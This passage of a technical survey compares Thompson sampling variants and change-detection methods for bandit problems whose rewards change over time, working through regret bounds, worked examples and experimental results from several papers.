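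For gradual changes, the 2023 theorem uses nearly the same two assumptions as the sliding-window analysis, but it assumes that any two arms' means are within Δ of each other in at most FΔT^β rounds. With γ = 1−1/T^(1−β), regret is of order T^β(ln T)². However, the theorem requires the means to drift very slowly compared with the algorithm's memory. If they drift by up to σ = 0.0001 per round and γ = 0.995, Δ would have to be above 1, which is impossible for rewards between 0 and 1. With the same drift and γ = 0.968, a Δ slightly above 0.1 is enough.

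### Why discounting is harder to analyze than a window

Once τ rounds have passed since a breakpoint, every reward in a sliding window has the current mean, so the window's average has no systematic error. Under discounting, rewards from before the breakpoint never disappear completely. Qi and colleagues deal with the remaining bias in three steps, here with γ = 0.995:

1. They give up on the first D rounds after each breakpoint and count every one as a mistake. D is chosen so that the weight of any older reward has become tiny. For γ = 0.995, D is about 1,780 rounds, nearly nine times the effective memory. This long wait is the source of the extra logarithm in the first term of the bound.
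2. After D rounds, all the rewards from before the breakpoint together weigh at most γ^D/(1−γ), or about 0.026 of a single play. They can therefore shift the arm's average by at most 0.026/N.
3. For an arm that the learner plays often, this shift is negligible. But a neglected arm can have N = 0.01, and then its average may consist entirely of old rewards. Since the shift can't exceed 1, and a number between 0 and 1 is never larger than its square root, they replace the limit with √(0.026/N) ≈ 0.16/√N.

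The square root makes the limit on the bias larger, but the limit then shrinks as 1/√N, like the standard deviation of the draws. The bias is therefore never more than about a sixth of the uncertainty that the algorithm already allows for. An arm that the learner hasn't played since the breakpoint keeps its outdated average, and the proof works because that arm's posterior is so wide.

Low draws for the best arm cause a second difficulty. In the proofs for fixed rewards, the chance that the best arm's draw is high enough changes only when the learner plays that arm. With discounting, it changes in every round because N keeps shrinking. Qi and colleagues found a bound that holds in all rounds, but it adds another logarithmic factor.

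The proof doesn't cover Raj and Kalyani's Beta version. Agrawal and Goyal's argument for Beta posteriors uses an exact link between the beta and binomial distributions that requires whole-number counts, but discounted counts are fractions. The 2023 preprint concluded that other bounds on the tails of the beta distribution wouldn't make its method work here.

### Experiments with the normal version

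In the 2023 experiments with abrupt changes, runs lasted 100,000 rounds, with between 5 and 30 Bernoulli arms and new random means in each phase. Thompson sampling had almost the same regret with discounting as with a sliding window. Discounted UCB, which adds an exploration bonus to the same discounted average, had regret close to proportional to T with many arms.

Qi and colleagues found that discounting did worse than the sliding window when rewards changed gradually. Ordinary Thompson sampling did very well in one case, where the best arm changed only twice in 10,000 rounds and its lead was small.

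Qi and colleagues normally capped the standard deviation at 0.2, a fifth of the highest possible mean. When they restricted the means to lower values, the performance of discounted Thompson sampling fell more than that of its competitors, and lowering the cap in proportion improved it significantly. Scaling the cap this way requires knowing the highest mean in advance.

The 2025 experiments included rewards with normal noise and means that differed widely, with five arms and five phases. These are the regrets after 100,000 rounds:

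| Algorithm | Draws with standard deviation λ/√N | Draws with standard deviation 2λ/√N |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Thompson sampling | 333,835 | 305,064 |
| Discounting | 41,790 | 52,909 |
| Sliding window | 83,731 | 83,150 |

Discounting had about half the regret of the window. The wider draws that the theorem requires made discounting perform worse, which Qi and colleagues attribute to excessive exploration. Under discounting, an arm's N can fall close to 0, which makes its draws very wide even without the widening, while an arm in a window has either at least one full play or none.

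The settings may also explain part of the difference. If both algorithms used the recommended formulas, as they did in the paper's Bernoulli experiments, discounting had an effective memory of about 2,400 rounds and the window was about 8,100 rounds long, while each phase lasted 20,000 rounds. A shorter window might have done much better. For Bernoulli rewards, the window was competitive with the best algorithms in the comparison.

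### Combining a long memory with a short window

*Non Stationary Multi-Armed Bandit* (Cavenaghi, Sottocornola and colleagues, 2021) combines discounting with a window in an algorithm called f-dsw Thompson sampling. The algorithm keeps two beta posteriors for each arm. The *historic trace* uses all past rewards with discounting, and the *hot trace* uses only the last n rewards from that arm. In each round, the learner draws one value from each posterior, combines the two with a function f, and plays the arm with the highest result. Cavenaghi and colleagues tested the minimum, the maximum and the mean as f.

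The window here covers recent plays of one arm, not recent rounds. If the learner stops playing an arm, its hot trace stops changing, as in Dynamic Thompson sampling, while its historic trace widens. If the algorithm takes the maximum of the draws from the two traces, a high draw from the historic trace is enough for the learner to play the arm again. If it takes the minimum, a low draw from the unchanged hot trace can prevent this.

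In one simulation, four arms started with mean rewards of 0, 0, 0.1 and 0.3. The first arm's mean jumped to 0.7 after 250 of the 1,000 rounds, and the second's jumped to 0.9 after 500. The minimum version adapted only slightly better than ordinary Thompson sampling, and the mean version missed the second change. Plain discounting earned the most reward, with the maximum version and a sliding window close behind. In another simulation, where the leading arms got worse instead, the mean version earned the most.

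Cavenaghi and colleagues also generated thousands of random environments in which each arm had a fixed probability of changing in each round. They measured reward as a percentage of what always playing the current best arm would earn. With abrupt changes, the mean version fell from about 96% to 85% as the probability of change rose from 0.1% to 2%, while ordinary Thompson sampling fell from about 96% to below 74%. When the arms' means moved gradually to their new values, the mean version stayed above 94%. A sliding window alone stayed below 90% and did worse than ordinary Thompson sampling.

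For its experiments on real data, *Non Stationary Multi-Armed Bandit* turns prediction tasks into bandit problems. In a log of crimes in Baltimore, for example, each crime is a round, the nine police districts are the arms, and the learner gets a reward of 1 if it guesses the right district. The other tasks are identifying insects from sensor readings, recommending news topics and predicting which microbes are in the air. The paper's figures are percentages of correct guesses, except for the microbes, where they are percentages of the best possible reward.

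| Data | Ordinary | Discounting | Window | f-dsw, minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baltimore crimes | 14.55 | 14.11 | 14.18 | 14.61 |
| Insects, abrupt changes | 28.80 | 39.22 | 39.94 | 40.24 |
| Insects, incremental changes | 35.35 | 38.82 | 39.72 | 40.47 |
| News topics | 51.49 | 51.46 | 50.79 | 53.70 |
| Air microbes | 81.94 | 80.93 | 81.42 | 86.06 |

The minimum version did best on every dataset, including two more insect datasets, although it had nearly failed in the simulation with improving arms. One possible reason is that in most of these tasks only one answer is right in each round. If one district's share of crimes rises, the combined share of the others must fall, so a neglected arm often improves at the same time as the leader declines, and the learner can see the decline. A headline, by contrast, can become more popular without any other losing clicks. The minimum version also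 had two settings to tune on part of the data, while discounting and the window had one each. Cavenaghi and colleagues proved no regret bound for any version.

### Discounting or a window

Discounting needs less storage than a sliding window because it doesn't keep a list of recent arms and rewards. With ten arms, discounting stores 20 numbers, while the window in Fiandri and colleagues' main experiment also needs a list covering 2,940 rounds. Qi and colleagues' 2025 paper gives the same storage requirement for both methods, proportional to the number of arms, but this omits the list that its window update uses.

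Discounting also phases out old rewards more smoothly than a sliding window does. When a burst of lucky successes leaves the window, the arm's average can drop within a few rounds even though the arm hasn't changed. Discounting spreads the same drop over hundreds of rounds.

Which method reacts faster depends on the size of the change. For a fair comparison, both averages should be equally noisy. If an arm gets every play, a discounted average with factor γ is as noisy as a plain average of (1+γ)/(1−γ) rewards, or about 400 for γ = 0.995. (The posterior has the width for only 200 rewards, so the learner explores as if it had half the evidence it really has.) Suppose arm A's mean has been 0.6 for a long time and drops below arm B's mean of 0.5. If the learner keeps playing A, its average takes this many rounds to fall to 0.5:

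| A's new mean | Discounting, γ = 0.995 | Window of 400 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 81 | 133 |
| 0.45 | 219 | 267 |
| 0.49 | 478 | 364 |

Discounting reacts faster to large drops because the newest rewards have the highest weight. It reacts more slowly to the smallest drop because old rewards keep a little weight for a long time, though a delay matters little when A is only 0.01 worse than B.

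Discounting and sliding windows each have one main setting, and the recommended formulas for both require the horizon and the number of breakpoints. For 50,000 rounds and three breakpoints, the 2023 formula for discounting gives an effective memory of about 130 rounds. The 2025 formula gives about 425 if λ is 1, the same as Fiandri and colleagues' formula for the window length. Cavenaghi and colleagues tuned both methods on real data and chose effective memories of 1,000 to 10,000 rounds for discounting and windows of 3,200 to 12,800 rounds. With these settings, the two methods' results differed by less than one percentage point on every dataset.

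## Detecting a change and discarding the past

A learner that uses a window or discounting forgets old rewards at the same rate whether or not anything has changed, so it keeps using rounds to relearn which arms are worse even if the means stay fixed. A learner could instead keep all its data and discard it only when recent rewards no longer fit the earlier ones. Between breakpoints, its regret would be close to that of ordinary Thompson sampling.

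### Drawing the time since the last change

Mellor and Shapiro (2013), in *Thompson Sampling in Switching Environments with Bayesian Online Change Point Detection*, treat the time of the last change as one more unknown quantity. They assume that in each round, with a small fixed probability h, a change occurs and gives an arm a new mean, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The *run length* is the number of rounds since the last change. A learner that knew the run length could use ordinary Thompson sampling on the rewards since then. Their algorithm, Change-Point Thompson Sampling, keeps a probability for every possible run length, along with the success and failure counts that go with it. In each round, the learner does the following:

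1. Draw a run length according to the current probabilities.
2. For every arm, draw a value from the beta posterior that uses only the rewards within that run length.
3. Play the arm with the highest draw and observe the reward.
4. Multiply the probability of each run length by the probability that its counts had given to this reward. Counts of α and β predict a success with probability α/(α+β).
5. Move a share h of the total to run length 0, which starts with flat posteriors. Increase every other run length by one round, and rescale the probabilities to add up to 1.

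Suppose h, the probability of a change in each round, is 0.001, and arm A has given 60 successes and 40 failures with no sign of a change. Then A fails ten times in a row. If nothing changed, the probability of these failures was about 1 in 5,000. If A's mean changed just before them, the probability was 1 in 11, because under a flat prior every number of successes from 0 to 10 is equally likely. The failures are therefore about 456 times as likely if the mean changed at that point. When changes a few rounds later are also counted, the probability of a change during the last ten rounds rises from 1% to about 45%. The learner therefore draws a short run length in nearly half of the rounds, and in those rounds it ignores the 100 older rewards. If it used the full history, A's posterior mean would still be 0.54.

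This method raises no alarm, and a chance streak of failures doesn't permanently erase anything. If A starts succeeding again, the long run length regains probability and the old rewards count once more.

### One change process or one per arm

In the *global* version, all arms change at the same time, so the algorithm keeps a single run-length distribution for all of them. Ten failures from the leading arm are then also evidence that the old records of the neglected arms are out of date. In the *per-arm* version, each arm has its own run-length distribution, and a reward from one arm gives no information about changes in the others.

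When the learner doesn't play an arm, the per-arm version skips step 4 for that arm because there is no reward, but step 5 still moves probability to run length 0. After n rounds without a play, the arm has changed with probability 1−(1−h)ⁿ, or about 10% after 100 rounds if h is 0.001. Suppose the leading arm's mean is 0.6 and the unplayed arm's is 0.4, both known almost exactly. Whenever the learner draws a run length too short to include the unplayed arm's last play, that arm's posterior is flat and its draw exceeds 0.6 40% of the time. By a rough calculation, the learner tries the arm again after about 60 rounds, compared with about 400 for ordinary Thompson sampling in the earlier example.

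The number of possible run lengths grows by one in every round, so after a million rounds an exact learner would store a million sets of counts. Mellor and Shapiro cap the number and shorten the list whenever it is full, using a method by Fearnhead and Clifford. Run lengths with a probability above some cutoff stay unchanged. The others are kept or dropped at random, and those kept receive the cutoff as their new probability. With a cutoff of 0.01, a run length with probability 0.002 has a 20% chance of being kept and having its probability raised to 0.01, so its expected probability remains 0.002.

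The switching rate h is also unknown in practice. To learn it, the algorithm keeps a probability for each combination of a run length and a number of past changes. After t rounds, it estimates the rate as (a+1)/(t+2), where a is the number of past changes. The number of combinations grows with the square of the number of rounds, so the algorithm has to discard more of them to stay within its storage cap.

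### Results of Change-Point Thompson Sampling

Mellor and Shapiro ran each algorithm 100 times, for a million rounds each, in three environments. In the first, all arms changed together, once every 10,000 rounds on average. In the second, each arm changed separately. In the third, every mean moved randomly in each round. The table gives regret in thousands.

| Algorithm | Arms change together | Arms change separately | Random movement |
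|---|---|---|---|
| Global, known rate | 5.9 | 13.8 | 97.9 |
| Per-arm, known rate | 12.1 | 13.0 | 107.1 |
| Global, learned rate | 6.7 | 13.8 | 116.6 |
| Per-arm, learned rate | 29.4 | 30.8 | 117.0 |
| Discounted UCB | 15.5 | 16.8 | 162.4 |
| UCB | 178.3 | 175.1 | 194.5 |
| Random choice | 333.1 | 336.4 | 325.9 |

(The paper labels these figures as numbers of mistakes, but random choice would make at least 500,000 mistakes in a million rounds. The value of 333,000 matches the reward that random choice loses with five arms.)

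The global version did almost as well as the per-arm version even when arms changed separately, while the per-arm version had twice the global version's regret when they changed together. Learning the change rate hurt performance slightly when all arms shared one change process and a lot when each arm had its own, probably because each arm has only its own few changes to learn from. The advantage over discounted UCB was large for shared changes and modest for separate ones.

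The algorithms did less well on the 2006 PASCAL challenge, which had six simulated website problems, most of them periodic. The winner, Adapt-EvE, combines UCB with a change test and made 34,700 mistakes in total. Mellor and Shapiro's global algorithm made 67,200 and their per-arm algorithm made 39,600. Variants that tested for changes only in the arm being played made 35,800 and 37,400, respectively. Mellor and Shapiro had tuned their settings on this challenge and used the same settings in every other experiment.

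Another test used a log of clicks on Yahoo's front page, with five articles at a time and no information about the readers. The global algorithm chose a suboptimal article 49% of the time, its variant that follows only the played arm 44%, UCB 53% and discounted UCB 57%. Each figure has a standard error of 2 to 4 percentage points, so the lead over UCB could be due to chance.

The result for exchange rates looks much stronger, but the test was easier than real trading. The learner had to predict whether a currency would rise or fall over the next 100 ticks of two minutes each. The global algorithm was wrong about 352,000 times in roughly a million predictions, against 606,000 for discounted UCB and 623,000 for random guessing. Consecutive predictions cover nearly the same 200 minutes, so a learner that sees each result immediately, as bandit algorithms normally do, already has most of the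 information it needs for the next prediction. A trader would have to wait 200 minutes for each result. Mellor and Shapiro acknowledge that the set-up is unrealistic. They prove no regret bound for any version of their algorithm.

### Testing for a change and starting again

A simpler approach is to run a statistical test alongside the bandit algorithm and clear the counts when the test signals a change. *A Change-Detection Based Thompson Sampling Framework for Non-Stationary Bandits* (Ghatak, 2020) does this for two arms with normally distributed rewards. After each restart, the learner uses ordinary Thompson sampling for a fixed number of rounds. It then plays only the arm with the higher mean reward and compares the mean of that arm's last n rewards with the mean of the rewards before them. If the means differ by more than a threshold, the learner resets both arms.

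The number of recent rewards depends on the smallest change worth detecting, Δ, the standard deviation of the rewards, σ, and two error probabilities. One is the probability $P_M$ of missing a change, and the other is the probability $P_F$ of a false alarm in a single test. Ghatak's derivation leads to

$$n = \left(\frac{\sqrt{\ln(1/P_M)} + \sigma z_F}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

where $z_F$ is the number of standard deviations that a normal variable exceeds with probability $P_F$. For Δ = 0.3, σ = 0.5 and error probabilities of 1%, n is about 122. (The formula printed in the paper lacks the square, which would give 11.) A false-alarm probability of 1% per test is too high, however, because the learner repeats the test in every round. Lowering it to one in a million raises n only to about 227.

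Ghatak assumes that both arms always change at the same moment, so the learner can detect any change by watching one arm. If only the other arm improved, the learner would never detect it. Ghatak also assumes that changes keep arriving at a fixed average rate. The learner loses some reward after each change, so regret per round can't fall to zero over time, although the analysis concludes that it does. For a fixed rate of change λ and T_N rounds of Thompson sampling after each restart, the paper's own bound on regret per round tends to a constant multiple of λ ln T_N.

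Ghatak tested the algorithm on a simulated phone that switches between a conventional radio band and a faster millimeter-wave band, which buildings easily block. The best band changed about every 2,000 rounds. The algorithm had lower regret than discounted Thompson sampling, discounted UCB, Rexp3 and a UCB algorithm with a different test for detecting changes. Both bands changed together and the changes were large, which suited the algorithm well.

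### False alarms and delays

Researchers first worked out most of the theory of change detectors for algorithms based on confidence bounds. Liu, Lee and Shroff (2017), in *A Change-Detection based Framework for Piecewise-stationary Multi-Armed Bandit Problem*, combined UCB with the CUSUM test, which Page introduced in 1954. The detector averages an arm's first M rewards and then keeps two running totals, one for increases and one for decreases. For decreases, each new reward y changes the total g to

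$$\max\big(0,\; g + \text{initial average} - y - \varepsilon\big)$$

While the mean stays the same, the total falls by ε per play on average and keeps returning to zero. If the mean drops by more than ε, the total climbs steadily. The detector signals a change when the total reaches a threshold b.

In the earlier example, arm A's mean drops from 0.6 to 0.3 while arm B's stays at 0.5. With ε = 0.05, the total rises by 0.25 per play after the drop. The table uses Liu, Lee and Shroff's formulas for this case, assuming the initial average is accurate.

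| Threshold b | Average plays until detection, at most | False alarms in 10,000 plays, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 44 | 338 |
| 20 | 84 | 6 |
| 30 | 124 | 0.1 |

A higher threshold increases the delay proportionally but reduces false alarms exponentially. With b = 20, the learner loses about 84 × 0.2 ≈ 17 in reward before it detects the drop, compared with about 500 when it used its full history. Each false alarm also reduces reward, because the learner must relearn which arms are worse.

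CUSUM requires the user to choose ε, and therefore to know roughly how small a change can be. Besson, Kaufmann and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Change-Point Detection for Tackling Piecewise-Stationary Bandits*, avoid this with a likelihood-ratio test. After n plays of an arm, the detector considers every way of splitting the rewards into an earlier and a later part. For a split after s plays, it calculates

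$$s\,\mathrm{kl}(\hat\mu_{\text{before}},\hat\mu_{\text{all}}) + (n-s)\,\mathrm{kl}(\hat\mu_{\text{after}},\hat\mu_{\text{all}})$$

which measures how much better two separate means fit the rewards than a single mean does. It signals a change if the largest value over all splits reaches a threshold. Besson and colleagues prove that one version of the threshold keeps the probability of ever raising a false alarm on an unchanging arm below a chosen δ. In practice they recommend the lower threshold $\ln(n^{3/2}/\delta)$.

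Suppose an arm has 1,000 plays with an average of 0.6 and its mean drops to 0.3. With their δ for 20,000 rounds, the test detects the drop after about 90 more plays. Under full-history Thompson sampling, the arm's average would take 500 more plays to fall to 0.5. If the mean instead drops only to 0.5, the test might never detect the change. The 1,000 earlier plays limit how well the old mean is known, so the evidence can never exceed 1,000 × kl(0.6, 0.5) ≈ 20, however many plays follow. The threshold is already above 18 after 8,000 plays and keeps rising.

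In simulations with 20,000 rounds, five arms and up to six breakpoints, CUSUM restarted about 11 or 12 times per run, the likelihood-ratio test about three times, and a test that compares the two halves of a fixed window less than once. Besson and colleagues also found an error in Liu, Lee and Shroff's proof of their regret bound. The proof applies an inequality that holds for a fixed number of observations to a random number of observations.

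### Why unplayed arms need forced exploration

Every detector uses only an arm's own rewards, so its statistic for that arm doesn't change while the learner plays other arms. If the neglected arm's mean jumps from 0.4 to 0.9 while the leader's stays at 0.6, as in the earlier example, the CUSUM detector with b = 20 needs about 47 plays of the neglected arm to detect the jump. The learner will take a long time to make those plays unless it samples the arm specifically to check for changes.

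Liu, Lee and Shroff therefore make the learner choose an arm at random in a fraction f of the rounds. With two arms, each arm receives at least f/2 of the rounds, so 47 plays take up to 94/f rounds. The learner loses 0.3 in expected reward in each of these rounds, or about 28/f in total. Over 10,000 rounds with the change halfway, it also loses about 1,250f from the forced plays. The sum of these two losses is smallest, at about 375, when the learner forces 15% of its rounds. Over 100,000 rounds, the smallest loss is about 1,190, with 5% forced rounds. The loss therefore grows by a factor of about √10 when the run is ten times as long, while the loss of full-history Thompson sampling grows about tenfold. Garivier and Moulines's lower bound still applies to a learner with a detector, because the forced rounds provide the plays of worse arms that the bound requires.

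To test how much exploration to force in practice, Besson and colleagues multiplied the amount that theory recommends by a constant and averaged regret over thousands of random problems with 20,000 rounds.

| Algorithm | Recommended amount | Half | One tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL-UCB with CUSUM | 973 | 640 | 347 |
| KL-UCB with likelihood-ratio test | 611 | 404 | 252 |
| KL-UCB with a sliding window | 826 | 826 | 826 |
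| KL-UCB with full history | 515 | 515 | 515 |

With the recommended amount of forced exploration, even the better detector did worse than no detection. In some of these random problems the best arm never changed, so forced exploration had no benefit. With a tenth of the recommended amount, the better detector had half the regret of KL-UCB. The regret guarantee, of order √(ΥKT ln T) when changes are large, requires widely spaced breakpoints, which the simulated problems didn't have.

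Other results also favor active detection. On the Yahoo click log with five articles, Liu, Lee and Shroff fitted regret as a power of the number of rounds, T. The exponent was 0.69 for UCB with CUSUM and 1, meaning linear regret, for UCB with a sliding window or discounting. With 100 articles, the exponent for CUSUM rose to 0.85 because each detector received far fewer plays. Liu, Lee and Shroff set ε and M using knowledge of the data.

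Later papers reduce the regret from exploration or separate exploration from the bandit algorithm. *Detection Augmented Bandit Procedures for Piecewise Stationary MABs* (2025) lets any algorithm for fixed reward distributions, such as Thompson sampling, choose the arms except in scheduled rounds of forced exploration. With ten arms and 5% forced exploration, each block of 200 rounds begins with one play of every arm. When the change detector raises an alarm, the procedure restarts from scratch. *DAL* (2025) keeps the rewards from forced rounds out of the bandit algorithm's history, so the algorithm's usual regret bound holds between restarts. The forced rounds and the detection delay appear as separate terms in the regret.

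In *Diminishing Exploration* (2024), the learner explores less often as the time since the last restart grows. It can also ignore an alarm if the arm that changed is still worse than the best one, which avoids a needless restart. *A Modularized Framework for Piecewise-Stationary Restless Bandits* (2026) combines diminishing exploration with a restart rule for restless arms and proves a regret bound that grows with T as √(T ln T).

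### Leaving the full history only on evidence

In October 2026, Gulati and colleagues introduced *e-process-authorized Thompson sampling* (e-ATS), which limits how often a learner abandons its full history by mistake. Every arm has two beta posteriors. One uses all of the arm's rewards, and the other discounts older rewards, with an effective memory of about 200 rounds. At first, only the full-history posteriors affect the choice of arm, so the algorithm is identical to the optimistic version of Thompson sampling described earlier. An arm's discounted posterior can affect its score only after the arm's rewards provide enough evidence of a change.

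The evidence compares two models of the arm's rewards. In one, the arm has a single mean, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. In the other, it has one mean before a certain play and another mean from that play onward, each drawn in the same way. For a block of rewards with S successes and F failures, the probability of the exact sequence, averaged over the unknown mean, is

$$m = \int_0^1 x^S(1-x)^F\,dx = \frac{S!\,F!}{(S+F+1)!}$$

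The evidence for a change at a given play is

$$L = \frac{m(\text{rewards before})\; m(\text{rewards from then on})}{m(\text{all rewards})}$$

Checking every play as a possible change point would be slow, so the algorithm checks only plays 2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 9, 12 and so on as candidates, each about 25% later than the last. The total evidence E is a weighted average of the candidates' L values, with weight 1/(j(j+1)) for the jth candidate. L is set to 1 for candidates the arm hasn't reached yet.

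For example, suppose an arm succeeds four times and then fails four times. Each block has probability 1/5, and the whole sequence has probability 1/630, so L = 630/25 = 25.2 for a change at the fifth play. That candidate has weight 1/20, and E, the weighted average over all candidates, is about 2.8. After eight successes followed by eight failures, E is about 68, and a ninth failure raises it to about 120.

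The threshold is K/α, where α is the acceptable probability of leaving the full-history algorithm by mistake. Gulati and colleagues use α = 0.05. With four arms the threshold is 80, so the arm in the example crosses it at the ninth failure. With 64 arms, it is 1,280.

### Why the threshold works

Suppose an arm's mean is constant and drawn uniformly. L is the probability of the observed rewards under the change model divided by their probability under the constant model. Its expected value is exactly 1, because weighting each sequence by its probability under the constant model cancels the denominator, and the change model's probabilities add up to 1. The same argument applies to each further play, so the expected value of L after the next reward equals its current value, which makes L a *martingale*. E is a weighted average of these martingales with fixed weights, so it is also a martingale,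 and it starts at 1.

By Ville's inequality, a non-negative martingale that starts at 1 has a probability of at most 1/c of ever reaching c. For example, a gambler who starts with 1 dollar, plays only fair games and stops on reaching c dollars always has an expected wealth of 1 dollar. If the probability of reaching c dollars were above 1/c, the expected wealth would be more than 1 dollar.

Each arm's evidence therefore crosses K/α with probability at most α/K, and the probability that any of the K arms crosses is at most α. This bound holds for any number of rounds, so the threshold doesn't depend on the horizon. The learner's choices don't invalidate the bound, because the learner picks each arm before seeing its reward. Until an arm crosses, e-ATS makes the same choices as optimistic Thompson sampling given the same random draws, so the probability that it ever makes a different choice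 is at most 5%.

An arm that crosses the threshold is permanently authorized, but the algorithm also measures whether the disagreement persists. For each arm, it averages the differences between the rewards and the full-history predictions over roughly the last √T plays. The larger this average, the more weight the discounted posterior gets. If recent rewards agree with the full history again, the weight falls towards zero.

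The 5% limit applies to an average over means drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, so the probability could exceed 5% for some means. The limit also holds only when rewards never change, and Gulati and colleagues prove no regret bound for changing rewards. The algorithm has no forced exploration, so an arm that improves while the algorithm rarely plays it may never get enough plays to cross the threshold.

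Even with plenty of plays, evidence of a change may accumulate slowly. For a change of 0.5 in the mean with four arms, Gulati and colleagues' general theorem guarantees authorization with 95% probability after 479 further plays if the arm had 1,000 plays before the change, and after 755 if it had 300. If it had 100, the theorem gives no guarantee, however many plays follow. The theorem is conservative, so actual delays can be much shorter, as in the example with nine failures.

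### Results with and without authorization

To isolate the effect of authorization, Gulati and colleagues compared e-ATS with a version in which the discounted posteriors could act from the start. This version is the adapting algorithm whose results appeared earlier next to those of optimistic Thompson sampling. The comparison used two collections of simulated problems. They fixed the design of the main one before running it, and took the types of change in the other, the replay suite, from earlier papers. The table adds e-ATS to those regrets per round:

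| Algorithm | 1,820 stationary problems | Main suite, 16,380 changing problems | Replay suite, 4,500 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic Thompson sampling, full history | 0.0116 | 0.0494 | 0.2157 |
| e-ATS without authorization | 0.0294 | 0.0540 | 0.1414 |
| e-ATS | 0.0116 | 0.0390 | 0.1530 |

Across all 1,820 stationary problems, e-ATS authorized only one arm. In a separate check with means drawn from the uniform prior, at least one arm crossed the threshold in 9 of 12,000 runs, far below the 5% limit. Compared with the version without authorization, e-ATS had 28% lower regret on the main suite but 8% higher regret on the replay suite.

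The e-process seems to matter less than having some threshold. Gulati and colleagues replaced it with the likelihood-ratio test at Besson and colleagues' recommended practical threshold, and regret was almost the same, at 0.0392 on the main suite and 0.1529 on the replay suite. With the stricter threshold, which limits false alarms for every fixed mean, regret rose to 0.0418 and 0.1750.

The reversal may be partly due to how often rewards change. In one type of problem on the replay suite, all arms change together about 50 times per run, while the closest equivalent on the main suite has between one and five changes. Old rewards become outdated much faster on the replay suite, so waiting for evidence does more harm. By the end of a run, 38% of the arms on the replay suite had received authorization, compared with 10% on the main suite. But the frequency of changes can't be the whole explanation,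 because one type of problem on the main suite also has many closely spaced breakpoints, and e-ATS did better on average there too.

The number of arms also matters. On the main suite, the version without authorization had slightly lower regret with four arms, but e-ATS had lower regret with eight or more, and its advantage grew to 0.039 per round with 64. One likely reason is that a memory of 200 rounds shared among 64 arms holds only about three plays of each, so using it too readily wastes a lot of exploration. On the replay suite, however, the version without authorization did better with both four and 32 arms. Gulati and colleagues say their experiments can't separate the effects of delayed adaptation, short memory and the choices that follow.

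Another comparison tested e-ATS against 16 established methods on the replay suite, which contains nine types of problem, each with a 4-arm and a 32-arm version. This table shows some of the methods' average ranks out of 17, where 1 is best.

| Method | Four arms | 32 arms | Overall | Regret per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL-UCB with likelihood-ratio test | 3.56 | 2.56 | 3.06 | 0.1048 |
| Sliding-window UCB | 4.56 | 3.00 | 3.78 | 0.0999 |
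| Change-Point Thompson Sampling, global | 5.78 | 5.89 | 5.83 | 0.1168 |
| UCB with CUSUM | 9.89 | 6.11 | 8.00 | 0.1357 |
| Beta-SWTS | 9.44 | 7.44 | 8.44 | 0.1326 |
| e-ATS | 12.56 | 6.89 | 9.72 | 0.1530 |
| Ordinary Thompson sampling | 15.33 | 14.78 | 15.06 | 0.2220 |

Mellor and Shapiro's 2013 algorithm ranked best among the Thompson sampling methods in the comparison. Unlike e-ATS, it reacts without first testing a threshold, and its uncertainty about old records leads it to try neglected arms again. The method that ranked best overall uses forced exploration. Gulati and colleagues implemented all the established methods themselves, using the settings recommended in the original papers without tuning them on these problems.

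## Adapting when the amount of change is unknown

Most of the repairs described so far have a setting that should match how much the rewards will change. The recommended windows and discount factors depend on the number of breakpoints, and the CUSUM detector must be given the size of the smallest change worth detecting. The people running a news site that is about to serve a million visitors don't know either value.

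A rough calculation shows what a wrong guess does. An average over τ rewards has an error of about 1/√τ, so a learner with a window of τ rounds loses about that much per round, or T/√τ in total. When a mean moves, old rewards mislead the learner for about τ rounds, so a total movement of V adds a loss of about Vτ. For 1,000,000 rounds, ignoring constants and the number of arms, the sum T/√τ + Vτ gives these losses:

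| Total movement V | Window that balances the two terms | Loss with that window | Loss with a window of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | full history | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 1 | 10,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| 8 | 2,500 | 40,000 | 90,000 |
| 64 | 625 | 80,000 | 650,000 |

A window chosen for V = 1 loses ten times as much as necessary if nothing changes, and about eight times as much as necessary if V is 64.

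### Four measures of change

Suppose a two-armed problem has ten breakpoints in 1,000,000 rounds, and each moves at least one mean by 0.1. Seven move both means together, as when readers click less at night. The other three change which arm is best. Arm B takes a lead of 0.05, loses it 100 rounds later, and much later regains it and keeps it. Researchers measure the change in such a problem in four ways, each with a different bound on regret.

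| Measure | Value here | Order of the regret | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakpoints, Υ | 10 | √(ΥT) | 3,200 |
| Changes of the best arm, S | 3 | √(ST) | 1,700 |
| Significant shifts, L | 1 | √(LT) | 1,000 |
| Variation budget, V | 1 | V^(1/3) T^(2/3) | 10,000 |

These figures also omit constants, logarithms and the number of arms. Counting only changes of the best arm can lower the limit considerably. In Min and Russo's model of a front page with 25 slots, about 25 articles arrive for every two changes of the best slot, so √(ST) is about 3.5 times smaller than √(ΥT). *Future Information-Directed Sampling for Bayesian Nonstationary Bandits* (2026) reports that recent frequentist work has achieved the √(ST) rate.

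In *Tracking Most Significant Arm Switches in Bandits*, Suk and Kpotufe (2021) define a significant shift as the point when every arm has become bad since the last such shift. An arm becomes bad once its total loss over some stretch of n rounds, compared with the best arm in each round, reaches √(Kn). With two arms and a gap of 0.05, the worse arm takes 800 rounds to become bad. B's lead of 100 rounds in the example therefore doesn't count as a significant shift, because staying with A loses only 5 in that time, below the threshold of about 14.

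Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2014) introduced the variation budget V in *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards*. V is an upper limit on the sum, over all rounds, of the largest change in any arm's mean in each round. They proved that no algorithm can guarantee regret below order (KV)^(1/3) T^(2/3) under this condition.

The proof cuts the run into batches of n rounds and makes one randomly chosen arm better than the others by ε in each batch. If ε is about 1/√n, a batch is too short for a learner to identify that arm reliably, so the learner loses about nε = √n per batch, or T/√n in total. Shorter batches raise this loss but use up the budget V faster, because the means move by ε at the start of each batch. The T/n batches together use about T/n^(3/2), which equals V when n is (T/V)^(2/3).

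For T = 1,000,000 and V = 1, the hardest problem has 100 batches of 10,000 rounds, with gaps of 0.01. A learner loses about 100 in each batch, or 10,000 overall. Counting breakpoints gives the same figure, since √(100 × 1,000,000) = 10,000. With a total movement of 1, the breakpoint count therefore gives the smaller limit when there are fewer than about 100 jumps, and the variation budget does when there are more.

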